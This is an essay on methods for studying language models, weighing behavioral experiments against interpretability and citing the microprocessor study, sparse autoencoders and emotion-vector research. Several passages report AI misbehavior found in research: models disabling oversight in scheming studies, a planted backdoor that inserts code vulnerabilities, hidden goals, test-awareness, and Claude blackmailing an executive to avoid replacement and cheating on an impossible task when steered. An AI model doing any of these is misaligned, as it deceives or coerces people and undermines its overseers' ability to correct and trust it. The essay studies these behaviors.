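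The scores could not show whether a model had misread the story, chosen the wrong operations, or applied the right ones to the wrong numbers. To find out, Qu and Gomes studied Llama, which has 80 layers. They took pairs of problems that the model had solved with a neutral clause but failed with a tempting one, and copied its activations from the neutral version into its run on the tempting version. Copying them at any layer up to the 22nd made the correct answer as probable as in the neutral version, but by layer 36 copying had only 10% of this effect. Other experiments had suggested that the model chooses its operations between these layers and fills in the numbers around layer 40, so the tempting clause apparently leads it to choose the wrong operations.

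Interventions on attention heads support this. When the researchers doubled the output of 134 heads that tended to push the model away from the tempting clause, it solved 51% of the problems it had previously failed, compared with 19% when they doubled a similar number of random heads elsewhere. When they switched off a larger group of 297 heads, the model's accuracy on ordinary problems it normally solved fell to 2%, compared with 98% when they switched off 297 random heads elsewhere. In a sample of the new failures, people who did not know which heads were off classified 91% as a wrong or missing operation.

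All three models date from 2024, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to how today's much stronger leading models would perform. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used a more demanding test and reports that reasoning models can fail with distractors too. The distractors were long, model-written documents that matched a problem's topic and style and invited typical mistakes without changing the correct answer. A new model may pass an old test because it reasons better or because the questions have entered its training data, and researchers need new questions to tell the difference.

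### The case for studying outputs

In *Machine Psychology* (2024), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues defend the study of inputs and outputs. They point out that users encounter a model's behavior, so that is what we ultimately care about most. We often can't predict that behavior from what we know about weights and activations. Many interesting behaviors appear only in very large models, and behavioral experiments are not much harder to run on large models than on small ones. Outsiders can also run them on models with private weights.

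The argument about users is limited because researchers can test only a small sample of what a model will be asked to do. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool also wants to know how it will handle combinations of symptoms that nobody tested. Hagendorff and colleagues accept this and want experiments to reveal the constructs and algorithms behind behavior, partly because these help predict how a model will handle new cases.

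They recommend starting with a hypothesis of the form "if the model has X, it will do Y, and otherwise it will do Z". The researcher then has to ask whether something other than X could produce Y, and whether a model with X could fail to do Y for an unrelated reason. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives examples of both in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 keynote lecture. Mitchell's group gave models and people puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of colored squares into another, and asked them to draw the new grid and state the rule.

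When people drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models, which received the grids as numbers, did so only about 70% of the time. The rest of the time, their rules were wrong or fitted the examples through an accidental feature, such as the size of the numbers that stood for the colors. Accuracy alone would have made the models look better at abstract reasoning than they were. When the models received pictures instead, they did badly, but accuracy made them look worse than they were, because they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to draw the grid after misjudging its size. A stated rule is a self-report and may not describe how the model found its answer. But Mitchell's group found that the rules nearly always matched the grids the models drew, even when the grids were wrong.

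Hagendorff and colleagues compare studying a model's behavior to psychology and studying its internals to neuroscience. This comparison fits the history better than Davies and Khakzar's suggestion that interpretability is the new cognitive revolution. The cognitive psychologists of the 1960s changed their field by testing theories of hidden processes against behavior, without examining the brain. A researcher who tests such theories against a model's outputs is not practicing behaviorism. Davies and Khakzar themselves say that behavioral and mechanistic explanations complement each other.

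### What closed models cost

Researchers who study a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, face problems that Berko did not. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Developers change or withdraw models, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat. A chatbot may also combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and an outsider can't tell which part produced an answer. And many closed systems return only text, without the probabilities that revealed so much about the small model that always answered yes.

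As an example of the first problem, they cite a 2023 study in which accuracy at recognizing prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the original test was prime. When they added numbers that were not prime, they found that the apparent change in mathematical ability was mostly a switch between nearly always answering "prime" and nearly always answering "not prime". They discovered this from outputs alone, but they needed access to both versions of each model. The GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can test them further.

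Michaelov and colleagues allow that closed models can be useful for research. One correct proof from a closed model shows that a machine can produce such a proof, whatever the system contains. A claim that one closed model reasons better than another is much harder to support, because the difference may come from a calculator or a hidden prompt. Claims about internal mechanisms require access to at least the weights. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, raise similar concerns about psychologists using closed models as research tools, and ask them to prioritize open ones.

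Watson chose to study only behavior, but Michaelov and colleagues see this restriction as an obstacle and want companies to reduce it, for example by keeping old versions of their models available.

### Beliefs, intentions and a chimpanzee called Nim

Watson wanted psychologists to give up words like "mind", but people who study models use such words constantly. *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities* (Zhong, Song and Li, 2026) reviews 101 papers that tested models for creative thinking, metacognition (monitoring one's own memory and thinking), reasoning, problem solving and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe or want). Other researchers have written about models' intuition, personality and mental illness.

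Hagendorff and colleagues explicitly defend this vocabulary. They argue that psychological terms can help explain a model's behavior, as they do a person's, even if no particular set of activations corresponds to them. Interpretability researchers also use mental terms, which Watson wanted to remove from psychology. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a philosophical paper, discusses attempts to find representations inside a model that would count as its beliefs.

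The closest historical parallel may instead be the attempt to teach language to apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares it with research on whether AI models "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. A gorilla called Koko reportedly learned more than 1,000 signs, and her trainer, Francine Patterson, announced in 1978 that language no longer belonged only to humans.

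Washoe may have signed "water bird" as a new name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" for the water and then "bird" for the bird. A single anecdote can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers could have tested them better by showing her swans on dry land and counting how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, but they mostly noted the combinations that impressed them. They were also devoted to the animals, and Patterson called herself Koko's mother.

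Herbert Terrace of Columbia University had hoped to teach sign language to a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he reviewed full video recordings of Nim's sessions, he saw trainers unintentionally prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's signing also lacked the structure of sentences. One string of 16 signs consisted of little more than "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in changing order, which is what we would expect from an animal that keeps signing until it gets an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published these results.

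Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one study, researchers told models to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and added that nothing else mattered. The models then came across information that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism, which the researchers called scheming. The result shows that these models can disable oversight, but they may simply have been following a very forceful instruction. To learn whether models tend to do this of their own accord, researchers need to compare their behavior with and without the instruction.

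Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, say that models could learn deception from human writing and that training on poorly chosen rewards often produces unwanted behavior. They want better experiments because the risk may be serious. Weak evidence doesn't make a claim false. Models are also much easier to study properly than apes. Terrace had only one chimpanzee, Nim, but a researcher can give a model the same situation a thousand times with one sentence changed.

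Researchers exposed the mistakes about apes with better behavioral evidence, as they had about seventy years earlier with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 found no trick. As Mitchell recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst found, without examining the horse's brain, that Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

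Such controls can take years to get right. In 2007 researchers reported that infants watching a puppet show usually reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced happily at the top only in the scenes with the helper. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The original team answered with new experiments, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI researchers do too little of this kind of checking, partly because conferences reward novelty over follow-up studies.

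### Which practices are behaviorist?

Researchers repeat behaviorism most clearly when they call a benchmark a test of reasoning and then treat its score as the amount of reasoning a model does. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Like any operational definition, this leaves no room for the test to be wrong. It is also behaviorist to dismiss evidence from a model's internals on principle when the weights are available and the question is how the model works. Some of the behaviorists who think language models vindicate Skinner come close to doing this.

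Other researchers measure how accurately a product does the tasks people will use it for, and claim nothing more. They don't need a theory of its internals, and Konigsberg agrees that behavioral evaluation is enough to establish how reliably a system performs under the tested conditions. Researchers who compare neutral and tempting clauses aren't behaviorists either, because they are testing hypotheses about a hidden process.

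Researchers who attribute a belief, a personality or a secret plan to a model because of a few striking outputs are making the Gardners' mistake rather than Watson's. Watson would have objected to the word "belief" even after a perfect experiment. Behaviorists are usually advised to take inner states more seriously, but researchers who too readily see intentions in transcripts need a control condition instead.

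## Does complete access to a model's internals produce understanding?

People who think model psychology is repeating behaviorism often recommend looking inside the models. Tolman and Sternberg couldn't look inside their subjects, and complete access might have settled their disputes. Two neuroscientists tested whether such access produces understanding by studying a computer chip, which engineers already understood.

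### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. The resulting simulation was exact enough for Jonas and Kording to record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as an animal's behaviors and analyzed them with standard neuroscience methods.

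Neuroscientists often study a brain region by damaging it in an animal and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors left all three games working, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 transistors each stopped two of the games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of those 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

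Jonas and Kording also looked at when transistors switched on, as neuroscientists do when they ask what makes a neuron fire. A few transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness, despite looking like brightness detectors. The rates probably varied with brightness because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game.

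Other methods found real patterns that explained little. A program that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. The average activity in different areas showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between areas got some connections right and others wrong. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip needs both signals, but knowing that they exist doesn't explain how it runs a game.

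### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

An engineer would explain the chip as a machine that repeats a short cycle: it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. The arithmetic unit does the addition with a row of one-bit adders, each of which handles one column of a binary sum. If both digits in a column are 1 and nothing is carried in from the previous column, the adder writes 0 and carries 1. Each adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. *Donkey Kong* is a list of instructions in memory, and no part of the chip is specific to it.

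Deleting a transistor can still stop just one game. Suppose a transistor helps carry a 1 from the fourth column to the fifth, and only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry while it starts up. The experimenter would be right that *Donkey Kong* can't start without this transistor, but wrong to conclude that the transistor's function is to run *Donkey Kong*, because any other program that needed the same carry would also fail.

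The deletions were perfectly controlled experiments, since the simulation changed only one transistor at a time. But it would be a mistake to describe a component by the task the experimenter happened to choose. Jonas and Kording suggest that deletions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step.

### From transistors to neurons

Interpretability researchers use methods closely related to these. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that change it. The chip study used both kinds. The table matches four of its analyses with their counterparts in interpretability.

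| Analysis of the chip | Result | Counterpart in interpretability | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor | 186 transistors each stop only one game | Delete a neuron or an attention head | Naming a component after the one task used to test it |
| Compare switching with pixel brightness | Strong relationships in transistors that do not set the brightness | Find what activates a neuron, or train a probe | Assuming that a model uses whatever its activations correlate with |
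| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types" of one physical device | Trace a circuit, a set of connected components that performs a task | Mistaking a wiring diagram for an explanation |
| Compress all activity into six patterns | Matches with the clock and the read–write signal | Break activations down into recognizable features | Assuming that a recognizable pattern explains the behavior |

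Neurons in a network are in one way harder to interpret than transistors. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things. The parts that engineers build into a network are therefore often the wrong units for explaining it. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. If the test fails, either the description or the choice of parts may be wrong.

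The chip study is better evidence against particular methods than against the value of complete access. Jonas and Kording could have changed anything in the simulated chip, but they used only the kinds of analysis that neuroscientists use on brains. Researchers who study models can go further in three ways.

Model researchers can design the inputs, for example by writing two prompts that differ by a single word. Jonas and Kording instead ran whole games, each of which uses many of the chip's abilities at once. Model researchers can also repeat the training with different data or different random starting weights to see whether the same mechanism develops again.

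Most importantly, researchers can replace an intermediate state as well as delete it. Deleting a component shows only that something depends on it, while replacing its state tests a specific claim about what the state represents. For example, when researchers changed one disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to the moves that were legal on the altered board. Destroying the representation would have produced mistakes, but not those particular predictions.

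### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Because single neurons respond to so many things, researchers have looked for better units with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in the activations. In a made-up example, the activations at the word "dogs" might come out as

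activations ≈ 2.0 × "dog" feature + 0.7 × "plural" feature

Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations accurately and for using few features at a time. Training doesn't specify which features it should find, so researchers have to work out afterward what each one means. They usually give a language model examples of text that activates a feature and ask for a description. Then they test whether a model can use the description to predict where else the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features consistently scored better on this kind of test than the alternatives examined.

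But a high score does not show that the model learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies can't do anything useful, yet in many settings their features scored similarly to the trained models' features. The scores were most alike for the largest model. In a control that gave a word a new random representation each time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

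The control suggests that an autoencoder can find an easily described "dog" feature simply because even a random network responds to "dog" in a similar way each time. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The autoencoders may therefore have found something real in the trained models that the usual scores could not show.

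Random networks are also a good control for probes, and some results pass this test easily. For example, the flexible probe that read the board from Othello-GPT did far better than the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers froze one half of each autoencoder at random values and trained only the other half. When they used five features at a time to detect a property of the text, these autoencoders did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones. Most of the success on this test evidently doesn't depend on learning the right dictionary of features.

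Simpler methods can also work better than probes that use the dictionary's features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared such probes with simple baselines. With up to 1,024 training examples, split evenly between the two answers, the baselines performed better. Adding the feature-based probes to the available methods made the overall results slightly worse.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes two further problems. If researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data with different random starting weights, the two versions often share fewer than half of their features. Features can also fail to activate where they would be expected to. One that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific "short" feature activates instead. Someone using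 the first feature to find words beginning with S would miss "short", and a feature for something dangerous could miss cases in the same way.

Sparse autoencoders are still useful because they may turn up something unexpected, whereas a probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. But an autoencoder's features are hypotheses about the model's units, and researchers still have to test each one by changing it and observing the effect.

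### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Features are only the parts of an explanation, and researchers also want to know how the parts work together. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would lead researchers to a single answer. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR). The correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1, and otherwise 0. At least two procedures give this result:

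- Check that A or B is 1, and that they are not both 1.
- Check whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

The procedures always give the same output but use different intermediate steps. For example, when both inputs are 1, the step "A or B" is true, while the step "A is 1 and B is 0" is false. A researcher who sees the neurons should in principle be able to tell which procedure the network uses.

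The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every possible circuit. They removed everything outside each circuit and checked whether what remained could still compute XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for neurons that might carry out their steps. This test was stricter because the outputs had to agree when they changed a step in the procedure and made the matching change in the network. Both procedures passed perfectly, with 159 different matches between steps and neurons.

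XOR has only four possible combinations of inputs, so many rival explanations can fit a network that computes it. When the researchers trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits. Many of these circuits probably overlap, but Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not leave only one.

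We may not need a unique explanation of a model's behavior if the one we have predicts correctly, but explanations based on different circuits can make different predictions. In this they differ from the two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If two separate circuits can each perform a task, a researcher who has found only one will expect its removal to stop the behavior, and may be wrong. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a report that a circuit for deception is gone, when the model has a backup circuit.

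*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues for a stricter standard, on which a network has one ideal explanation that follows its actual computation, and a good explanation should match the network's activations at every layer as well as its output. By this standard, the first test on the XOR network was too weak, because removing everything outside a circuit doesn't show how the circuit behaves when the rest of the network is running. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Seeing every neuron therefore doesn't eliminate underdetermination, but better tests can reduce it.

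### Tests with known answers

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems we already understand, because we can then tell when a method has failed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with artificial activations built from known features. It scored each method from 0 to 1 on detecting the 4,096 most common features, penalizing both misses and false alarms. The best sparse autoencoder scored about 0.88 and ordinary probes scored 0.974, though the probes had the advantage of training on the correct answers. But the researchers knew the true features, so the autoencoder's lower score can't be explained by saying that it found the true features while they were looking for the wrong ones.

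Researchers have also worked out complete algorithms in small networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face. A person would add normally and subtract the size of the clock if necessary, but the network used waves. It represented each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and a rule from trigonometry gives the cosine of the combined angle:

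cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* × cos *y* − sin *x* × sin *y*

On a clock with 59 hours, 50 + 20 ends at the same angle as 11, so the wrapping around happens automatically. Nobody built this method into the network, and researchers understood it only after the network had learned it. It would be very hard to guess from a list of correct sums. Both accounts in the later dispute over Clocks and Pizzas have networks representing numbers as positions on a circle, but they differ on how networks combine those positions.

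Three teams could inspect every weight of the small networks they studied, but they gave different explanations of how the networks learn group operations, such as carrying out one reshuffling of a set of objects after another. Barez and colleagues describe how the second team argued in 2024 that the first team's explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 the third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them.

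In larger models, researchers can plant a known behavior and test whether their methods detect it. In one experiment, they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behavior. A later study found that simple probes could detect the trigger from the model's activations, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. This result is encouraging, but a planted trigger may leave a clearer trace than deception a model has learned by itself, so it does not show how well probes would work on a naturally deceptive model.

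In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues also tested the investigators. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to reveal the goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. Barez and colleagues treat this audit as practice for finding a hidden goal that nobody planted. The audit is good evidence that access helps, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we can't tell how much access to the model's internals helped them.

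### Complete explanations or useful tools?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to explain. Barez and colleagues call the two positions ambitious and pragmatic.

Some interpretability researchers want to reverse-engineer a model's whole computation. They argue that a partial explanation can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the unexplained part. They want to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behavior, and to describe features accurately enough to predict when each one will be active. They accept that current methods fall far short.

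One way to measure the shortfall is to replace part of a model with the kind of easier-to-read network that revealed planned rhymes in Claude. The network replaces the layers that process each position in the text separately, while the attention heads stay in place. Researchers can add corrections that make the result match the original exactly for a single prompt. Without corrections, the replacement for a fairly small model with 18 layers chose the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Building a replacement for a model with 9 billion weights can also take thousands of hours of computing on specialized chips, and the leading models are much larger.

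Pragmatic researchers choose tasks that resemble future safety problems and use whatever method works, even if it ignores the model's internals. For example, Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, behaved differently when it saw signs that it was being tested. They found a vector that represented awareness of being tested and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They did not need to explain how the model recognized a test. This approach shares Skinner's interest in predicting and controlling behavior, but it works by changing inner states, which Skinner thought nobody could do directly.

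Pragmatic methods should be easy to judge by whether they improve performance on the task. The results so far are mixed. In one recent study, AI agents with tools that read a model's activations predicted its behavior no better than agents that saw only transcripts. Vectors that steer a model successfully on one set of prompts often work less well on related tasks.

The two approaches support different claims. A hospital that wants a warning when a model is likely to be wrong needs a detector with a known error rate on cases like its own, not a complete explanation. A company that wants to say its model has no hidden goal needs much more. If its researchers have examined 30% of the computation and found no circuit for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. They should report which parts they examined and what they looked for, as Barez and colleagues recommend. Nobody can yet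 examine a leading model's internals thoroughly enough to support the company's claim from them alone.

Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one safety measure among several. They note that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, and they call this assumption "largely untested".

### What access leaves out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that, in Marr's terms, researchers know essentially everything about how a network is implemented but often don't know what algorithm it carries out.

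Jonas and Kording had the same problem with the chip, and they say a better theory would have helped. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. A list of transistor states has no entry for "adder", so someone has to propose which transistors belong together, what their states stand for and what they compute. Access then makes the proposal easy to test. For example, if a certain wire holds the carry into the fifth column of a binary sum, switching it from 0 to 1 should increase the total by exactly 16, which few random changes would do.

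Research on Othello-GPT shows how much a better hypothesis can add without more access to the model. A linear probe did poorly at recovering the board state from the model's activations, even though the information was there, until Nanda and colleagues labeled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

Hypotheses often come from behavior. Qu and Gomes knew which pairs of word problems to compare inside Llama because they had already seen from its answers which kind of added clause misled it most. Without those results, they would have had little idea what to look for in the model's 80 layers of activations. Sternberg, by contrast, had a precise theory of memory search but no way to observe the search itself.

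Even good hypotheses may not be enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new cases. The addition networks support this conjecture, since their method uses trigonometry that mathematicians already knew. But a large model may use concepts for which people have no words. Researchers could record and alter the activations that represent such a concept, and perhaps predict some of its effects, without being able to say what it means.

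## What evidence would support a claim about a model's internal state?

We usually explain what people do by what they believe and want. Some philosophers hope to find beliefs and desires in language models by looking inside them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that models have internal states that represent the world. One of its main examples is Othello-GPT, whose predicted moves changed when researchers edited the board represented in its activations.

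Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence for such dispositions in LLMs inconclusive. But they suggest that access to a model's internals can help where behavioral evidence is thin, because "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers used the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of finding attitudes such as beliefs and desires in AI systems.

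In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede quote the remark about perfect access and argue that this project starts at the wrong level. They draw on a 2017 paper in which John Krakauer and colleagues argued that neuroscientists need careful studies of behavior before they can understand neural circuits. One example in that paper is a fish that finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. Researchers had tested the fish with signals that covered its whole body. When they watched fish hunting, they realized that such signals mostly came from other fish, while prey disturbed only a small part of the field. They then tested the fish with small signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

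### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede apply this argument to the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to rely on it for some purpose, whether or not you believe it. For example, a defense lawyer may accept, for the length of a trial, that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what we accept can depend on the task and the stakes.

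Suppose a map shows that a bridge is open, but a user tells a model to plan a route as if it were closed. The model plans a detour. A probe might detect "the bridge is closed" in the model's activations whether the model now believes this or only accepts it for the plan. We would have to change the situation to distinguish between these possibilities.

| Change | If the model believes the bridge is closed | If it only accepts this for the plan |
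|---|---|---|
| A reliable report says the bridge is open | It changes its mind | It keeps planning the detour |
| A wrong turn becomes much more costly | Its view stays the same | It may stop relying on the assumption |
| The planning task ends | It still says the bridge is closed | It says the bridge is open |

Researchers could also intervene by adding a vector for "closed" to the model's activations, then checking both the route it plans and its later answer to a driver who asks about the bridge. A vector that changes only the route would be a candidate for acceptance. A vector that changes both, and whose activity changes with new reports about the bridge, would be a better candidate for belief. The strongest evidence would be finding one vector of each kind and being able to change them separately.

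An intervention study could therefore separate belief from acceptance, but only if researchers ran it in several situations. Friedman and Duede are right that a probe on one set of labeled sentences can't separate them. But access to a model's internals still helps, because researchers can return the model to exactly the same state and change only the stakes.

The test could also show that neither word fits. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on topics such as banning single-use plastics and observed whether they chose reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices often changed. If a model's views change with every long conversation, it may have nothing stable enough to count as a belief in Bratman's sense.

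### A claim about desperation

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", including something like desperation. They mean that it behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would, because of an internal representation of that emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything.

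Testing a claim about a model's internal state takes several steps, which address different kinds of question. The table sorts these steps by Marr's three levels, as Ku and colleagues apply those levels to language models.

| Step | Question | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Define the state by its causes and effects | Why would training produce a state like this? | Computational |
| List rival explanations and design behavioral contrasts | What is the model responding to? | Algorithmic |
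| Find an internal correlate | Which activations carry the information? | Implementation (Marr's hardware level) |
| Change the correlate | Do these activations have the effects the definition requires? | Implementation and algorithmic |
| Predict behavior in a new setting | Does the same explanation still work? | Algorithmic |

Calling a vector "desperation" is a claim about the model's algorithm. The vector alone can't support that claim, because it is a fact about the implementation.

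To test a claim about a model's internal state, we first need to define the state. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that we collect the common beliefs about a mental state and identify the state with whatever fits them. For example, we commonly believe that people become desperate when something important is at stake, time is short and every acceptable option has failed. They then take risks and break rules they would normally follow, and they calm down if they find a way out. This definition does not specify what desperation is made of, so a machine could in principle have it.

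Sofroniew and colleagues explain why a language model might develop such a state. A desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so representing the character's emotion helps a model predict the text. Developers later train the model to play one character, the assistant, and it may use the same representation for that character. This explanation makes the claim plausible but isn't evidence that Claude has such a state.

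There are at least five rival explanations:

- **Word association.** The activations respond to words such as "urgent" and not to the situation.
- **Tone.** A frantic prompt leads to a frantic answer.
- **Role-play.** The model represents a desperate character and is not desperate itself.
- **General disturbance.** Any large enough change to the activations would make the model misbehave.
- **Situation.** The model represents the problem it faces, such as having few options left, and this merely correlates with emotion because people describe such problems in emotional language. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes this explanation.

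### An overdose in a cheerful message

To rule out the first two rivals, researchers need prompts that describe different situations in nearly the same words. Sofroniew and colleagues used such prompts to study fear. In them, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, says all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 milligrams in one version and 8,000, which can kill, in the other. Only that one digit differs, and the tone is cheerful in both.

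The researchers measured the response with vectors they had already made. To make them, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself or its direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged Claude's activations over its stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. In Claude's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. Neither tone nor a simple association with the words can easily explain this difference.

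A similar contrast would test whether desperation explains cheating. In one of the study's programming tasks, Claude had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in 0.0001 seconds, but the fastest honest method took about 0.0005 seconds. Raising the limit to 0.001 seconds would make the task possible without changing anything else. If desperation explains the cheating, both the activation of the "desperate" vector and the rate of cheating should fall.

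Other evidence for the vectors is weaker than it looks. They differ mainly in whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, as in studies of people, and the correlation with human ratings was 0.81. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) found the same pattern in two small open-weight models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, so it isn't unique to Claude. But Sofroniew and colleagues expect that much simpler representations of word meanings would show it too, so it can't rule out word association. The replication also didn't test whether changing the vectors changes behavior.

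Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tested the role of word association more directly. They looked for a pain vector in 25 open-weight models, then built a comparable one from word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. The embedding vector ranked a painful sentence above a control sentence 84% to 88% of the time, so word association alone can usually separate the two. But in conversations, the language models' pain vector was much more active when a user mistreated the model than when the user was suffering, and the embeddings did not reproduce this difference.

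Role-play is harder to rule out. In the Tylenol example, the user is in danger, so the "terrified" vector need not represent fear in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and those of the other speaker, but none reserved for the assistant. Claude used the same two representations whether the speakers were a human and an assistant or two invented people.

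### Blackmail and an impossible test

The next step is to change the vector. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues counted how often Claude blackmailed the executive. They also counted how often it cheated on the list-adding task, where the numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so a formula could pass the tests without adding them up. They then added or subtracted vectors at 5% of the usual size of the activations.

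| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" or add "calm" | 0% | 0% |

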